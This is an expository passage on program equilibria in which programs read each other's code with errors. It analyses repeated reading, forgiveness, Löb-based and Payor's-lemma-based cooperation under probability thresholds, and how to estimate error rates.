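Research on delegation supports the same point. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe Katz's 1991 result that hiring an agent under a contract the other side can't see leaves the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. They found that hiring can still help in games where players move in turn, if the other side sees that it is facing an agent. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, conclude that the benefit depends partly on the probability of observation and on whether the agent has incentives or,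 like a program, instructions.

In a program game, each program reads the other's rule, with some errors. Two programs that cooperate on a good reading and defect on a bad one are in equilibrium at a 10% error rate, without any randomising. Even if Ben is certain that every bad reading of Anna's program is an error, he can't gain by submitting a program that ignores its readings. He would average 1.30 by submitting DefectBot and 0.30 by submitting CooperateBot, compared with 2.80 for the program that follows its readings. Slight noise therefore destroys cooperation between programs that reason as Bagwell's follower does, but not between programs that must follow their readings.

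A cost of reading raises a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the leader at all. Pelosse (2024) explains in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that this happens because a follower who already knows what the leader will do won't pay to confirm it. In Pelosse's model, commitment keeps its value if the leader is unpredictable and the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

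A program that reads three times also uses more time and computing power, and its author might prefer to skip the readings. If Anna submits CliqueBot, Ben can't gain by skipping them, because a program without the readings is not a copy. But suppose her program accepts CooperateBot as often as it accepts a copy. At a 10% error rate, Ben averages 2.70 with CooperateBot and 2.80 with a copy, minus the payoff he loses by reading. He does better with CooperateBot if a reading lowers his payoff by more than 0.10.

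### Proving that a partner cooperates often enough

A Löbian FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its partner is certain to cooperate. If the partner's program includes an unreliable reader, its cooperation isn't certain, so no correct proof exists. Two Löbian FairBots with such readers would always defect against each other, even if the readers failed only once in a thousand games.

Alternatively, a program can require a proof that its partner cooperates with probability at least θ. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot applies such a threshold only to how the opponent treats DefectBot, so using one for cooperation extends his result.

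His 2022 note also shows how to turn a claim about probability into a count. The first n of a program's random bits have 2ⁿ possible values. To prove that a program takes some action with probability at least k/2ⁿ, it is enough to show that the program takes that action for at least k of those values.

Suppose each program's reader fails and shows DefectBot when the first three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight. Let θ be 7/8, and let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy with probability at least 7/8".

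1. If P is provable, the program finds the proof whenever it reads its copy correctly, and then cooperates.
2. It reads correctly for seven of the eight values of the first three bits, so P is true.
3. PA can prove that P is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. Each program finds the proof when it reads correctly, so each cooperates 87.5% of the time.

Löb's theorem still applies because P is an ordinary statement of arithmetic, although it is about a probability.

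The first drawback is that the two programs are in equilibrium only if the threshold θ equals the true rate of cooperation, 7/8. If θ is higher, P is false and two copies always defect. If θ is lower, Ben can gain by sometimes defecting on purpose. With θ = 3/4, for example, he can submit a program that cooperates exactly 3/4 of the time. Anna's program still cooperates 7/8 of the time, so Ben averages 2.875, compared with 2.75 for an honest copy.

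Anna also gives up the Löbian FairBot's protection from exploitation. If the two readers fail independently, her program cooperates while Ben's defects in about 11% of games.

The proof also has to cover the reader, which may be the hardest part of the program to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

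A more radical step replaces proof with belief. The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* writes B(s) for "the probability of s is greater than c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Löb's theorem fails when B replaces provability. One obstacle is that a conclusion can be less probable than the beliefs it follows from. If x and "x implies y" each have a probability above 0.9, then y is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8.

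A related theorem, Payor's lemma, avoids this obstacle. It states that if PA or a similar system proves "B(B(x) → x) → x", then it also proves x. For example, x could be "both programs cooperate". Each program would then cooperate if it found the following sufficiently probable: "if mutual cooperation is likely, it will happen". The proof is short:

1. By logic alone, x implies "B(x) → x".
2. A statement is never more probable than something it implies, so B(x) implies B(B(x) → x).
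3. By the assumption, B(B(x) → x) implies x. Together with step 2, this proves "B(x) → x".
4. A proven statement has probability 1, so B(B(x) → x) holds.
5. By the assumption again, x holds.

The post leaves open whether its rules of probability are consistent when statements can refer to their own probabilities. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, answers that a consistent system exists. But *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation under uncertainty as something that might work. The lemma also doesn't solve misreading by itself, because it requires both programs to cooperate whenever the condition holds, and a program that sometimes misreads its partner won't always do so.

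### Estimating the error rate

All of these remedies require some knowledge of how readings fail, which diversity tolerance doesn't provide. Repeated reading works only if the errors are at least partly independent, and the best values of g and θ depend on the error rate.

Authors could measure ordinary faults by sending known programs over the connection. If 10 of 100 test readings are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

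With forgiveness, it is safer to assume the higher rate. Anna would then set g to 0.52 instead of 0.60. If the true rate is 10%, this lowers a only from 0.960 to 0.952. If she sets g to 0.60 and the true rate is 18%, DefectBot averages 3.02 against her program while an honest copy averages only 2.86, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

A proof threshold causes problems whether it allows for too many errors or too few. If Anna plans for an 18% error rate and the true rate is 10%, Ben can defect an extra 8% of the time without losing her cooperation. If she plans for only 5%, the two programs never cooperate.

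Anna can't measure disguises in this way, but she can allow for them by forgiving less. If her program wrongly rejects 10% of copies and a disguise passes 30% of readings, g can be at most 0.47. If the disguise passes 60%, g must be 0.

Duclaux and colleagues imagine a designer who controls what each program can observe about the other. This designer could know the error rates and tell both players. Players who write their programs separately, without such a designer, would each have to estimate the rates.
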